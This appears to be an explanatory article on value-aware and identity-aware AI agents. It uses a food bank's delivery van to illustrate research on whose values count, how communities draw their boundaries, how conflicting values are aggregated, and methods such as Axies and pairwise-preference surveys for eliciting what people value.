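# Value-aware and identity-aware AI agents: designing agents that decide by the values of the communities they serve

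## What value-aware and identity-aware agents are

A value-aware agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using an explicit model of what people value and can explain its choices in terms of that model. An identity-aware agent takes account of its own identity, meaning the people and groups it counts as part of itself, or the identity of the people it serves. Both ideas come from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies many programs and people acting alongside one another. They matter most when a community holds several standards and no action satisfies all of them.

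### A food bank's van

Suppose a food bank owns one van, and an agent decides each morning which of several districts to send it to. The agent has the stock list, a road map and an estimate of how many people in each district are short of food. If its only instruction is to move the most food per mile, it will usually pick a nearby district with a large storeroom.

Something similar happened at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food from shops with non-profit organisations and finds volunteers to deliver it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) reported that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, because staff often allocated food for convenience. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so short drives favour recipients there. Sending food where need is greater means longer drives, and the charity has to work harder to find volunteers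 for them.

Treating agencies equally can waste food. *On the Equity-Efficiency Trade-off in Food-Bank Network Operations* (Firouz, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with five units of food and two agencies, the pantries or soup kitchens that hand food out. The first agency needs four units but can handle only one. The second needs eight and can handle five. Since the first can meet only 25% of its need, equal treatment limits the second to 25% as well. The food bank ships one unit to the first and two to the second, and the remaining 40% of the food goes to waste. Shipping four units to the second instead would waste nothing, but the second agency would meet half of its need and the first only a quarter.

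Real food banks face this conflict with less information. The Food Bank of Central and Eastern North Carolina serves 34 counties through more than 900 agencies, and it must commit each shipment before it learns how much food a county's volunteers and refrigerators can handle in that period. *Multi-Period Donation Allocation for Food Banks under Stochastic Capacity and Supply* (Orgut, Ivy and colleagues, 2026) treats equity there as directly opposed to getting the most food out quickly. *Sequential Fair Allocation* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2021) considers a truck that visits sites one after another without knowing how many people are waiting at the later stops. It proves that, over a wide range, any rule that narrows the differences between people's portions must leave more food undistributed. It adds that typically no single objective ranks one trade-off above another.

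Better planning software can therefore show a food bank what it would give up under each balance, but, as Lee and colleagues argue, optimisation alone cannot settle which balance to choose.

### Values, value systems, norms and communities

The standards in conflict here are values, which are lasting ideas of what is desirable, such as fairness or autonomy, that guide choices across situations. Psychologists have drawn up several competing lists of values, and *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), a study of value-aware robots, notes that no unified definition exists. Engineers use a working definition. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose interpretation depends on context.

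The food-bank studies show that the meaning of a value depends on context. In North Carolina, equity means that a county's share of the distributed food equals its share of the region's food-insecure people, while in Pittsburgh it means giving donations to recipients with greater need. Two van agents could therefore both carry the label "equity" and drive to different districts. The label needs a grounding, which defines how far an action or outcome promotes the value in a particular setting.

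Values also differ from goals and preferences. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 172 papers, found that researchers often use the three words interchangeably. It treats values as the most general of the three. People form goals from them in a particular context (reach every district at least once a fortnight), and preferences rank the options at hand (north before south today). The same preference can come from different values. A driver who wants to go north may be thinking of the hungry families there, or of getting home early.

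A value system is a set of values and the importance that a person or group gives to each. Two volunteers may both care about equity and short drives but still disagree because they weigh the two differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues express importance as numerical weights, while other researchers use a ranking.

Norms are more concrete. A norm, such as "no district waits more than two weeks", is a rule that governs how the members of a group, human or artificial, behave. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes norms as patterns of behaviour designed to satisfy a group's values, and gives the community rules of social media and the protocols of hospital doctors as examples. An agent can follow the two-week norm without knowing its purpose. If a flood closes the road and two districts pass their limit on the same day, the norm doesn't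 determine what to do, but an agent that also has the value behind the norm can use that value to decide.

The community is the people whose values the agent should serve. Lee and colleagues took from a dictionary their definition of a community as a unified body of individuals, particularly one linked by a common interest or policy. For the van, this could mean only the families who eat the food, or also the volunteers, donors and staff. The designer chooses whom to include, and that choice can change the answer to every later question.

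### Osman's definition

*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025), from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, defines value-aware AI as a system that identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and uses it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. Osman uses the definition as a roadmap, since each part requires a different kind of engineering.

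To identify and understand a value system, an agent must learn which values matter and have a formal definition of each. Osman observes that the AI literature has usually named values, such as "fairness", without formally defining them. A project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona seeks formal definitions of four principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). For a series of patient cases, doctors mark whether an action promotes, demotes or does not affect each principle, and an algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit their marks. An agent that serves a group must also combine the members' value systems, or help the members agree on one through argument and negotiation.

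To abide by the value system, a single agent needs a way to make decisions that fit the values, such as which district to choose today. A system of many agents needs norms that fit those values, such as the rule for dividing a region among several vans.

Osman describes explanation as the least developed part. It covers other people's conduct as well as the agent's, so it can include systems that never make decisions themselves. Osman's examples include tools that show doctors and trainee firefighters which values a possible action would promote. A van agent could show a human dispatcher the same information and let the dispatcher decide.

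Researchers differ on whether the value system belongs to the agent or to people. VALAWAI, a European research project on value-aware AI, started from a definition recorded in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research. It describes an AI with a component that works like human moral consciousness. This component acquires and maintains a value system, uses it to judge whether actions are acceptable, and is also aware of users' value systems. Osman's van agent abides by a value system that belongs to people, whereas an agent that fits VALAWAI's definition could in principle use its own value system to judge its users' instruction unacceptable. Builders should decide which kind of agent they want before anything else, because if the agent has its own values, somebody has to answer for where they came from.

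### What awareness adds to alignment

Value alignment is the wider problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. McKinlay and colleagues found that authors define it in diverse and often shallow ways, if they define it at all. The usual concern is behaviour, but an agent may behave well without any model of why that behaviour is good. For example, a program that copies a food bank's experienced dispatcher might share out food fairly for years although nothing inside it represents fairness. If the food bank then decides to give more weight to need, the program has no such weight to adjust, so staff must collect new examples and retrain it. If a pantry asks why the van never comes, the only explanation available is that the program's decisions resemble past ones.

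Della Santina and colleagues use firefighting to explain the difference. Firefighters with good situational awareness build a picture of the building, the people inside and the materials on fire. They use that picture to choose a course of action, and can afterwards say why they chose it. A value-aware system has a comparable picture of the values and norms that bear on a situation.

The case for explicit values has weak points, some of which its supporters acknowledge. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that turning values into computable quantities simplifies them, and that specifications written by hand may be wrong. They also cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people reach moral judgements mainly by intuition, with little deliberate weighing of values. If Haidt is right, an explicit value system is a reconstruction of how the dispatcher decides and may leave out part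 of what made the decisions good. A stored value system also doesn't guarantee that the agent acts on it. But the explicit model does give the community something it can inspect, dispute and correct.

### Two senses of identity

In business software, "agent identity" usually means the credentials a program uses to log in. Researchers on value-aware agents use "identity" in two other senses.

In one sense, an agent's identity is the set of people, groups and values that it counts as part of itself when it decides. Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026), in *The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from human examples, such as a parent identifying with their children, a soldier with a country, or a team member with the team. Their agents use a model called Computational Transcendence, in which an agent's utility includes the utility of whatever it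 identifies with. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish this from altruism because the agent still pursues its own benefit, under a broader view of what that includes, whereas an altruist gives up its own benefit for someone else's.

The other sense is social identity, a person's membership of groups such as a nationality, a profession or an online community. This identity belongs to the people the agent serves, and the agent only has to take it into account.

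The van's agent can have an identity that extends beyond its own van without taking social identity seriously, and vice versa. Suppose it counts a neighbouring food bank's shortages as partly its own and gives up a delivery slot when the neighbour runs low. It may still record each district only as a distance and a number of hungry people. A different agent might record that many families in one district eat only halal food and that many residents of another work nights, and choose the load and delivery time to suit them. Yet that agent may optimise only its own van's figures and ignore the neighbouring food bank's shortages.

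Paying more attention to social identity does not always improve an agent. When Lee and colleagues asked people to compare possible recipients of a donation, they left out addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at the clients' race, gender or age and bias the answers. A builder has to consider whether using each group membership helps the agent serve people or makes it more likely to stereotype them.

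### Where the ideas come from

Value-aware agents grew out of two older lines of work, value-sensitive design and machine ethics. Value-sensitive design is a method for designing technology in which designers elicit values from the stakeholders in each domain instead of taking them from a general list. Researchers in machine ethics set out to build artificial moral agents, programs that reason and act by ethical principles. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented the paper "Towards machine ethics" in 2004. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe value-aware agents as extending artificial moral agents to the many values that influence people's actual choices.

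The subject then received European funding. In June 2021 the European Innovation Council, which funds early-stage technology, opened a call named "Awareness Inside" and selected eight projects. One was VALAWAI, which develops tools for social media, social robots and medical decisions. The EU contributed about €3.9 million to it, according to the European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI* project page. Workshops on value engineering, the building of value-aware systems, began in Kraków in September 2023, and the fourth took place in Bremen in August 2026. Its call for papers, VALE 2026's *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)* (2026), includes generative AI and people's perception of value-aligned systems among its topics.

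Practical results have lagged behind the research programme. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, which covers VALAWAI's work from October 2023 to March 2025, lists an architecture, a prototype toolbox and initial data collection in the three domains. Its results on social robots come from six interactions with one robot.

Work on the agent's own identity developed separately. Jayati Deshmukh and Srinath Srinivasa introduced Computational Transcendence in Bangalore in 2022, and Deshmukh continued it with colleagues at the University of Southampton. Their 2026 paper offers its model as a foundation for "identity/value aware agents", but combining the two lines of work is still mostly an aim. In the paper's simulations, 25 agents play a repeated game in which each can cooperate or defect. An agent's identity consists of its neighbours in a network, and no agent represents a human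 value such as fairness.

### Explicit values and pooled ratings

Developers of language models commonly use another method to instil good behaviour. They ask many people to compare or rate the model's outputs, fit a reward function that predicts the pooled ratings, and train the model to score highly on it. A food bank could do the same by showing people pairs of delivery plans and asking which is better. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that rewards learned from human feedback are generally not explicitly linked to specific values.

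This matters because many reward functions can explain the same choices. Suppose the poorest districts are also nearest the warehouse. Raters who care about need and raters who care about short drives will then choose the same plans, and the fitted reward may reflect either concern. The difference appears only when a poor district far away joins the scheme, and by then the agent is already making deliveries. Pooling the raters' choices also hides disagreement. If 60 raters put need first and 40 put the volunteers' time first, the reward function still returns one score for each plan, and no one can recover the split from that score.

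*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes implicit systems, which acquire aligned behaviour through imitation or teaching, from explicit ones, which turn values or principles into something that can evaluate an action. Both kinds can learn from the same data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method learns from comparisons and demonstrations, but it is explicit because it keeps a separate reward for each value and a separate set of weights for each agent whose choices it observes. They tested it on simulated firefighting and route-choice problems. In route choice, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn, even though each value had its own reward.

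Pooled ratings have an advantage in open-ended work, where nobody could define every relevant value in advance. According to CORDIS, the VALAWAI project holds that aligning systems with curated data is insufficient. The project starts from this premise, and its experiments have not established it.

### The order of design

One existing scheme, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues credit to Liscio and colleagues, obtains a community's values in three steps: identify the values relevant to a decision, estimate each person's value system, and aggregate these systems into one. It assumes someone has already decided who belongs to the community, and it does not cover how the agent acts on the result.

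For the van, the food bank must first decide whose values count. It must then find out what those people value and define each value so that a machine can measure it in deliveries, miles and meals. The builder can write the rule for weighing one value against another only after this is done, along with a procedure for when those people disagree. The next step is to define the agent's identity, including whether a neighbouring food bank's shortage counts as its own. If a language model is to run the agent, the builder must get the model to follow these decisions, then test whether the agent's deliveries match the values it states. The last step is to measure whether dispatchers and families rely on the agent, and whether it deserves their reliance.

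## Deciding whose values count

Before a food bank can find out what its community values, somebody has to decide who belongs to the community. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the task of basing an AI system on society's views into three decisions: standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify those views), and aggregation (how to combine them into one). The term "standing" comes from law, where a person must have it to bring a case. Standing has had less attention than the other two decisions. Baum notes that research on AI ethics has dealt mainly with measurement, and research on collective choice mainly with aggregation.

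A designer cannot leave it to the agent to decide whose values count. If the food bank lets its agent poll the community about who should belong to it, the designer has already chosen whom to poll. Baum compares this to the history of voting, in which women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum argues that designers who hope to avoid ethical choices by letting a system learn its ethics from society still make this one, perhaps without noticing.

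Baum gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the Twitter users who interacted with it, so only those users had standing. A vocal minority soon taught it to post obscenities. A van agent that learned from whichever pantries telephoned most often would make the same mistake when distributing food.

### Who could have standing

The dispatcher is the van agent's only user, but value-sensitive design also considers indirect stakeholders, people who are affected by a system but never use it. Baum shows why they matter with the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. The occupants want to arrive sooner, while everyone else bears the pollution. One study Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. The families in the van's districts are also indirect stakeholders, but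 they have more at stake than anyone else.

The food bank owns the agent, pays for it and can switch it off. It has this power whether or not anyone gives it standing, so the designer should record which of its concerns, such as cost or reputation, count as values and which are only limits on the budget. The wider public has a weak claim to a say in how one van is run, but that claim grows if many food banks adopt the same software.

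Children eat the food but cannot easily answer a survey about trade-offs. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that leaving them out may do little harm where their parents have standing. Future people lack this protection because people tend to value future generations less than the present one. For a van, the near future matters most. A family that loses its income in March has no say in January, when the agent decides how much stock to hold back.

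Animals raise the same difficulty more acutely. Like unborn people, they cannot answer questions, so a human proxy has to speak for them. Baum considers farm robots that learn their values only from people, and warns that they could replace the empathy of farmhands with the callousness of farm management. A van that carries donated food affects few animals, so the food bank could reasonably leave them out, provided it records that decision. Baum also raises the question of standing for AI systems, which could outvote humans because anyone can copy them in large numbers.

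A system can protect a group without giving it a vote. Baum observes that a system with a fixed moral theory may treat future generations just as well as one that gives them standing, as long as the theory counts their welfare. The food bank could likewise protect infants by requiring a reserve of formula. However, such rules protect only against problems the designer foresaw.

### Four boundaries for one van

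A food bank could draw the boundary of its community in at least four ways, and each gives standing to different people.

| Boundary | Who gains standing | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership: people and organisations on the food bank's books | Registered pantries, enrolled volunteers, regular donors, staff | Families who eat the food but are on no list; hungry people in a district with no pantry |
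| Being affected: people whose lives the deliveries could change | Families in every district, including those the van skips; volunteers; pantry workers | Donors and board members with strong views but little at stake |
| Legal jurisdiction: adult residents of the counties the food bank serves | Taxpayers and voters who never deal with the food bank | Families just across the county line; children; volunteers who live elsewhere |
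| Self-identification: anyone who says they belong | Unregistered families, former clients, supporters from anywhere | Hungry people too ashamed to call themselves food-bank users |

Membership is the easiest boundary to apply, since the food bank already has a list of members. But the list reflects past service, which can be as uneven as it was at 412 Food Rescue, and pantries that rarely receive deliveries have little reason to stay registered. Counting only members' values could therefore let the best-served pantries vote to keep their advantage.

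The criterion of being affected fits the main reason for consulting people, which is that they should have a say in decisions that affect them. But which districts the van affects depends on where it goes, and the agent hasn't decided that yet. The designer therefore has to include everyone whom some plausible plan would help or harm, which can be a very large group. Deliveries also matter far more to some of these people than to others. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, argues for respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, a family that would miss meals and a volunteer who would lose half an hour both have standing, but the family has the stronger claim.

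A legal jurisdiction has a definite boundary, as well as courts and councils that can hear complaints. But problems such as hunger cross county lines. The law itself doesn't rely on territory alone. Baum explains that a person who wants to bring a case generally needs both citizenship of the jurisdiction and a sufficient connection to the matter.

Self-identification suits communities that keep no membership list, and it respects people's own view of where they belong. It is also the easiest boundary to abuse. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's aggregate values to bias the AI systems that follow those values. For example, a supermarket that wanted short collection trips could fill an open poll with its own employees.

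For the van, the best main test is whether a person is affected, because the people with the most at stake may not be on any list. Membership records and open invitations can help the food bank find them, and jurisdiction determines which laws apply. An online forum with no territory might start with its members and add the non-members its posts target. The agent's identity may still give some weight to people outside the boundary, but it can also give them none.

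### Divisions inside the boundary

If the food bank gives standing to groups, some people are represented several times and others not at all. A woman who drives for the food bank, collects food for her children and attends the church that runs a pantry would be represented three times, while a man who belongs to no group would not be represented. Giving standing to individuals solves that problem but allows large districts to outvote small ones. Baum cites the United States Senate, where each state has two seats regardless of population, as a deliberate protection for small states. The designer has to accept one of these two kinds of unfairness or combine the two approaches.

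A community's leaders may not speak for its members. RAi UK's *Responsible AI to Enable Flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025), a white paper from the body that convenes British research on responsible AI, says technology projects commonly reach communities through local partners. Those partners work within centuries-old hierarchies and may not benefit from challenging them. The white paper summarises a workshop and doesn't measure how common the problem is. The food bank can expect a mild version of this problem. A pantry manager is the easiest person to interview but may prefer one large weekly drop, while families would rather have smaller deliveries in the evening, so somebody should also ask the families without the manager present.

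A minority group can also contain smaller minorities. Suppose the food bank learns that many families in one district eat only halal food, and gives them a representative. A few of those families have a child who cannot eat wheat, but the representative orders flour and pasta. Appointing another representative for each smaller group has no natural end, because almost any group can be divided again.

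*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy. It considers the people developers pay to label AI outputs as harmful. If most labellers are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system that follows the majority will almost certainly cause harm. A developer could instead choose labellers whom the harm would affect most directly, who also tend to know more about its effects. The food bank could likewise start from a possible harm, such as a family receiving food it cannot eat, and look for the people who would suffer it.

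### Principles for people who disagree

A wide boundary brings in people who disagree, so the designer needs principles that they could all accept. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) looks for principles that people widely regard as fair, and discusses several ways to find them. Gabriel argues that finding the true moral theory and programming it into a machine would not solve the problem, because people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value. Evidence and argument alone would be unlikely to persuade everyone of the theory, even if it were true, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who remained unconvinced.

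One way to choose principles for an agent is to find an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. A church group may want a food van to reach every district because it holds human life sacred, and a doctor may want the same because hunger causes illness. Another way is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their position in society. Residents would choose the van's rule before learning which district they live in. People could also discuss and vote on principles, which can give the result legitimacy as well as a justification.

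*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of the veil with 2,508 participants. Participants who did not know their own position chose principles favouring the worst-off more often than those who did, and they more often endorsed their choice on reflection. Greater concern for fairness explained the difference, while political orientation and attitudes to risk did not. The veil changes what people choose, but it doesn't decide whose values count, because somebody still has to recruit the participants and describe the positions they might occupy. If those descriptions omit the district without a pantry, participants won't consider it when they choose.

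Whose values are counted also affects how much an apparent consensus is worth. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency, justice and privacy. The documents differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Private industry had produced the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

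Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply the demand for fairness to two common targets for AI systems: doing what people intend, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and that both ignore the need to justify the system to the people it influences. A van agent could carry out the dispatcher's intentions perfectly and still offer no justification to a family that receives nothing. They would instead align systems with principles that come out of fair processes. If they are right, a system's users have no special standing, because everyone the system affects is owed a justification.

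A fair process needs its own rules, including one about who takes part. Gabriel accepts that voting on principles could start a regress, since the rules for each vote must also be chosen, and replies that no procedure is perfect, so people must compare proposals and support those that work best. This is sensible, but the food bank must still decide who takes part at first and defend that decision.

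Zhi-Xuan and colleagues narrow what people have to agree on. They want many systems, each following standards that suit its social role and that its stakeholders have negotiated, and they reject the goal of a single system that satisfies humanity's combined preferences. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should avoid harmful language. The van's stakeholders would need to agree on how a food distributor should behave, but they could still disagree about religion and taxes.

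The people an agent serves may not agree on values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system can follow norms people would hypothetically agree to, and that parties can run separate systems where these place little burden on others. They add that people agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Separate systems would not help the food bank, since every district wants the same van and stock. Hypothetical agreement could fill small gaps, such as what to do when a road floods, but the designer would have to imagine what hungry families would accept.

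Actual negotiation is flawed too, because a family that needs the food can hardly refuse a bad offer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest that a fair agreement must start from a fair bargaining position, and perhaps also rest on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. A pantry's signature on a delivery agreement doesn't meet either condition.

### Limits on a community's values

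Even a fair process can produce a harmful demand. Suppose the congregation behind one pantry agrees to refuse food to people of another faith and to women who have left their husbands. The refusals would harm outsiders and some of the congregation's own members.

The food bank could deny standing to people with harmful values, much as some democracies take the vote from convicted criminals. Baum warns that someone would then have to define who is unfit, and that ideas of madness and mental illness have changed dramatically. A narrower remedy is to leave everyone's standing intact and restrict what the agent may do on their behalf. The congregation would still influence delivery times and the choice of food, but the agent would not carry out the congregation's refusals.

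Gabriel defends limits of this kind, arguing that governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there, and that designers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even those with wide local support. Human rights are the leading candidate for these constraints, partly because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. That breadth is also the best reply to the objection that such limits impose foreign values. RAi UK likewise notes that people may comply with the same right for different reasons.

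Rights provide limited guidance for the van. Gabriel explains that rights against harm have wide support but often do not determine which goals to put first. A right to food would give more guidance, but rights to goods and services have less support. Human rights doctrine also deals mainly with what states owe individuals, so how it applies to a charity's software still has to be worked out. In practice, rights are enough to rule out the congregation's refusals but not to decide between two hungry districts.

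The law adds courts and penalties, but laws can also be unjust. Gabriel points to serious injustices that people in the past found acceptable, and warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. The food bank therefore needs a way to revise its limits as well as its values. It also needs a plan for a pantry that won't accept them. Cutting off deliveries would punish families who had no part in the decision, so the food bank might send the food through another pantry nearby.

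### When participation gives cover

Critics of participatory AI, among them Mona Sloane, Abeba Birhane and their colleagues, argue that consultation can give an appearance of legitimacy to decisions already made. Suppose the food bank has signed a contract for routing software that maximises meals per mile, and then invites families to choose between morning and evening deliveries. The food bank can advertise that families took part, even though nothing the families said could have changed which districts receive food.

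Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, raise a related objection to systems trained on many people's moral judgements. When an AI system has wide social effects, they argue, everyone it affects should have good reason to accept its decisions. That reason could be evidence that the decisions are likely to be morally right, or the fact that a legitimate procedure produced them. They think pooled judgements provide neither. Nobody can check a disputed moral judgement the way doctors can check a disputed mole with a biopsy. The procedure also lacks legitimacy, in their view, because the contributors do not deliberate together and cannot know what policy the system will learn from their answers.

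Schuster and Kilov use the example of whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant waiting list. A referendum after public debate would give even the losing side a political reason to accept the result, but training a system on people's judgements about individual transplant cases would not. They extend the argument to reward models trained on human feedback and to constitutional AI, in which a model follows a written set of principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds a similar gap in these methods, because the people who judge a model's outputs have wide and largely unexamined freedom to decide which principle takes priority when principles conflict. This creates a risk of "alignment-washing", a false sense of ethical compliance.

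Schuster and Kilov ask whether people would consent to a procedure, and they count it as a failure if even one affected person has no good reason to accept it. Few existing institutions would pass this test. Their argument also concerns systems that shape whole societies, and one food bank van does not. An explicit value system partly answers their objection, because the food bank can publish the weight it gives to need and let people argue about it before the van leaves, but publishing the weight doesn't give anyone the power to change it.

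Skipping consultation is no safer, because designers who choose the values by themselves are the only people with standing, as Baum points out. It is better to decide in advance what participants can change. RAi UK recommends that local people help define what local involvement means. A food bank could let families' representatives redraw the community's boundary, reject an objective or stop the project, and tell them at the first meeting which of these powers they have.

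### Questions to answer in writing

The food bank should answer these questions before it gathers any data, and date the answers so that others can see if it later changes whose values count to suit a result. It should specify which people it means, such as "families in all nine districts, including the two without a pantry", because "the community" is too vague to check.

- What will the agent decide, and whom could any plausible decision help or harm?
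- Which boundary determines standing, and who loses standing because of it?
- Who speaks for children, for people who will need food later, and for anyone else who cannot take part?
- Does standing belong to individuals or to groups, and what happens to a person who belongs to several groups or to none?
- How will members be able to speak without going through their leaders?
- What must the agent never do, whatever the community wants, and who interprets that limit?
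- Which decisions are already final, and which can participants change or stop?
- Who can challenge these answers, and when will the food bank review them?

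## Finding out what a community values

Once the food bank has decided who belongs to its community, it has to find out what those people value. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step scheme called value inference. The first step, value identification, produces a list of the values that bear on the decision.

A mistake in the list of values affects every later step. Suppose the food bank's list includes need, speed and waste but not dignity. A mother who stopped collecting food because she had to queue on the pavement has no way to record her reason, and the agent may conclude that she needs little.

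Liscio and colleagues infer people's values from both what they do and the reasons they give for it. They argue that machine learning on behaviour alone is unlikely to produce good estimates, because people are often unaware of the values behind their choices. Value inference does not establish what a value means in practice. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* treats that as a separate problem, called value learning.

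### General and context-specific lists

The quickest way to list a community's values is to start from an existing list. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, consider this list a good starting point, partly because Schwartz based it on data from many cultures and described which values conflict. But they warn that such values are usually too abstract to predict behaviour. Concern for the community may lead one person to defend a polluting factory because it brings jobs, and another to oppose it because pollution harms people there. Similarly, almost all of the food bank's volunteer drivers would rate benevolence highly, so their ratings wouldn't help the agent choose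 a district.

*What Values should an Agent Align with?*, by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, tests Axies, a method for listing the values relevant to one context. A small group of annotators reads opinions that members of the community have written about the decision. When an annotator sees a new value behind an opinion, they add a name and some keywords to their own list. To reduce repetition, software picks the next opinion that is least similar to those the group has already read and the values the annotator has already listed. Annotators stop when new opinions no longer change their lists. The group then merges the lists, discussing the most similar pairs of values first, and writes a sentence for each value describing what a person who holds it wants.

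Six researchers, in two groups of three, applied Axies to two collections of Dutch opinions, 59,461 on lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 on a municipality's energy policy. For each topic, each researcher spent a little over an hour reading on average, and each group spent up to two hours merging. The four lists they produced had between 9 and 14 values each. The energy lists included landscape preservation and energy independence, which no general list would contain.

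Two graduate students with a background in policy then rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. Without knowing which list a value came from, they rated the context-specific values, which were made for each topic, considerably higher than Schwartz's. Another 72 crowd workers judged the lists and labelled opinions with the values they saw in them. The workers found Schwartz's values clearer than those made for the energy topic, but they applied the context-specific values more often and agreed with one another more when they did. Agreement was still low for every list.

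The experiment supports using context-specific lists, but it was small. The annotators and policy raters were all highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands, and the annotators worked on values research. The two groups produced different lists for the same topic. On COVID-19, one group listed "nuclear family" and the other "acceptance of misbehavior". Liscio and colleagues call the lists consistent because, for each value, crowd workers had applied a value from the other list to at least some of the same opinions. This is a weak test. The method also involves the community only passively, as the 2023 paper on value inference acknowledges. A food bank could correct for this by showing families and volunteers a draft list and letting them add or remove values.

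### Questionnaires and choices

A questionnaire reaches many people cheaply, including families who have never received a delivery and so left no record. But Liscio and colleagues warn that direct questions about values often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match real behaviour. Respondents can also give need, speed and waste ten out of ten each, because rating one value highly doesn't require them to rate another lower.

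A survey can make people face the trade-off. The opinions in the Axies study came from Participatory Value Evaluations, in which participants learn the effects of several policy options, choose a combination within the government's constraints, and can explain their choice. The food bank could give people a week's stock and fuel and ask them to plan the deliveries. Liscio and colleagues describe one method that estimates a person's value system from the choices and the explanations, giving priority to the explanations. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) uses estimates based on choices and explanations as the starting point for group decisions.

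In a pairwise choice, people see two options, or sometimes a few more, and pick the one they prefer. This is easier than rating an abstract value, but people can choose only from the options they are shown.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people about which chatbot responses they preferred, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four responses to each, including two that expressed opposite values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the responses matched only 41% of people's preferences.

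Developers usually collect preferences by asking people to choose between responses written by models. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four responses in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included at least one that reflected traditional values. A religious participant would usually have had to choose the secular response they disliked least, and the data would have recorded it as their preference. Asking a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. In further tests, fine-tuning on ordinary sets barely shifted a model towards a chosen value, while fine-tuning on the more varied sets usually succeeded. An AI judge made the choices in those tests, so they show that the varied sets contain the information a model needs, but not that people like the resulting models.

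Zhang and colleagues then used varied options to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Annotators explained 44% of their choices. Developers can use the resulting public dataset, Community Alignment, to train models for people with different values. The food bank faces the same problem if its routing software writes the delivery plans that families compare, since every plan may favour short routes. Some of the plans should come from people, including people in the districts the van seldom visits.

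Choices also don't reveal reasons. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people to rank four chatbot responses and then rate possible criteria for a good response from −10 to +10. Participants could also add their own criteria. The criteria revealed a conflict that a ranking alone would not have shown. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, while another was to include relevant Islamic context.

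To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. Scores based on the criteria predicted which of two responses a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. The criteria therefore describe the crowd better than they describe individual members, so an agent serving individual families would need more evidence about each one.

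### Deliberation and observed behaviour

In a deliberation, people discuss a decision and hear one another's reasons, and some work out what they value only while doing this. Liscio and colleagues think value inference needs both deliberation and private reflection, because people can often express their values only in concrete situations. A volunteer who has always put short drives first may change her mind after a father describes carrying shopping home from a pantry four miles away. A questionnaire completed that morning would not have recorded the change. But deliberation takes time and reaches few people. Unmoderated online discussions often become polarised or leave people out, and moderating them well takes a lot of staff. Liscio and colleagues suggest software agents could do some of the moderating.

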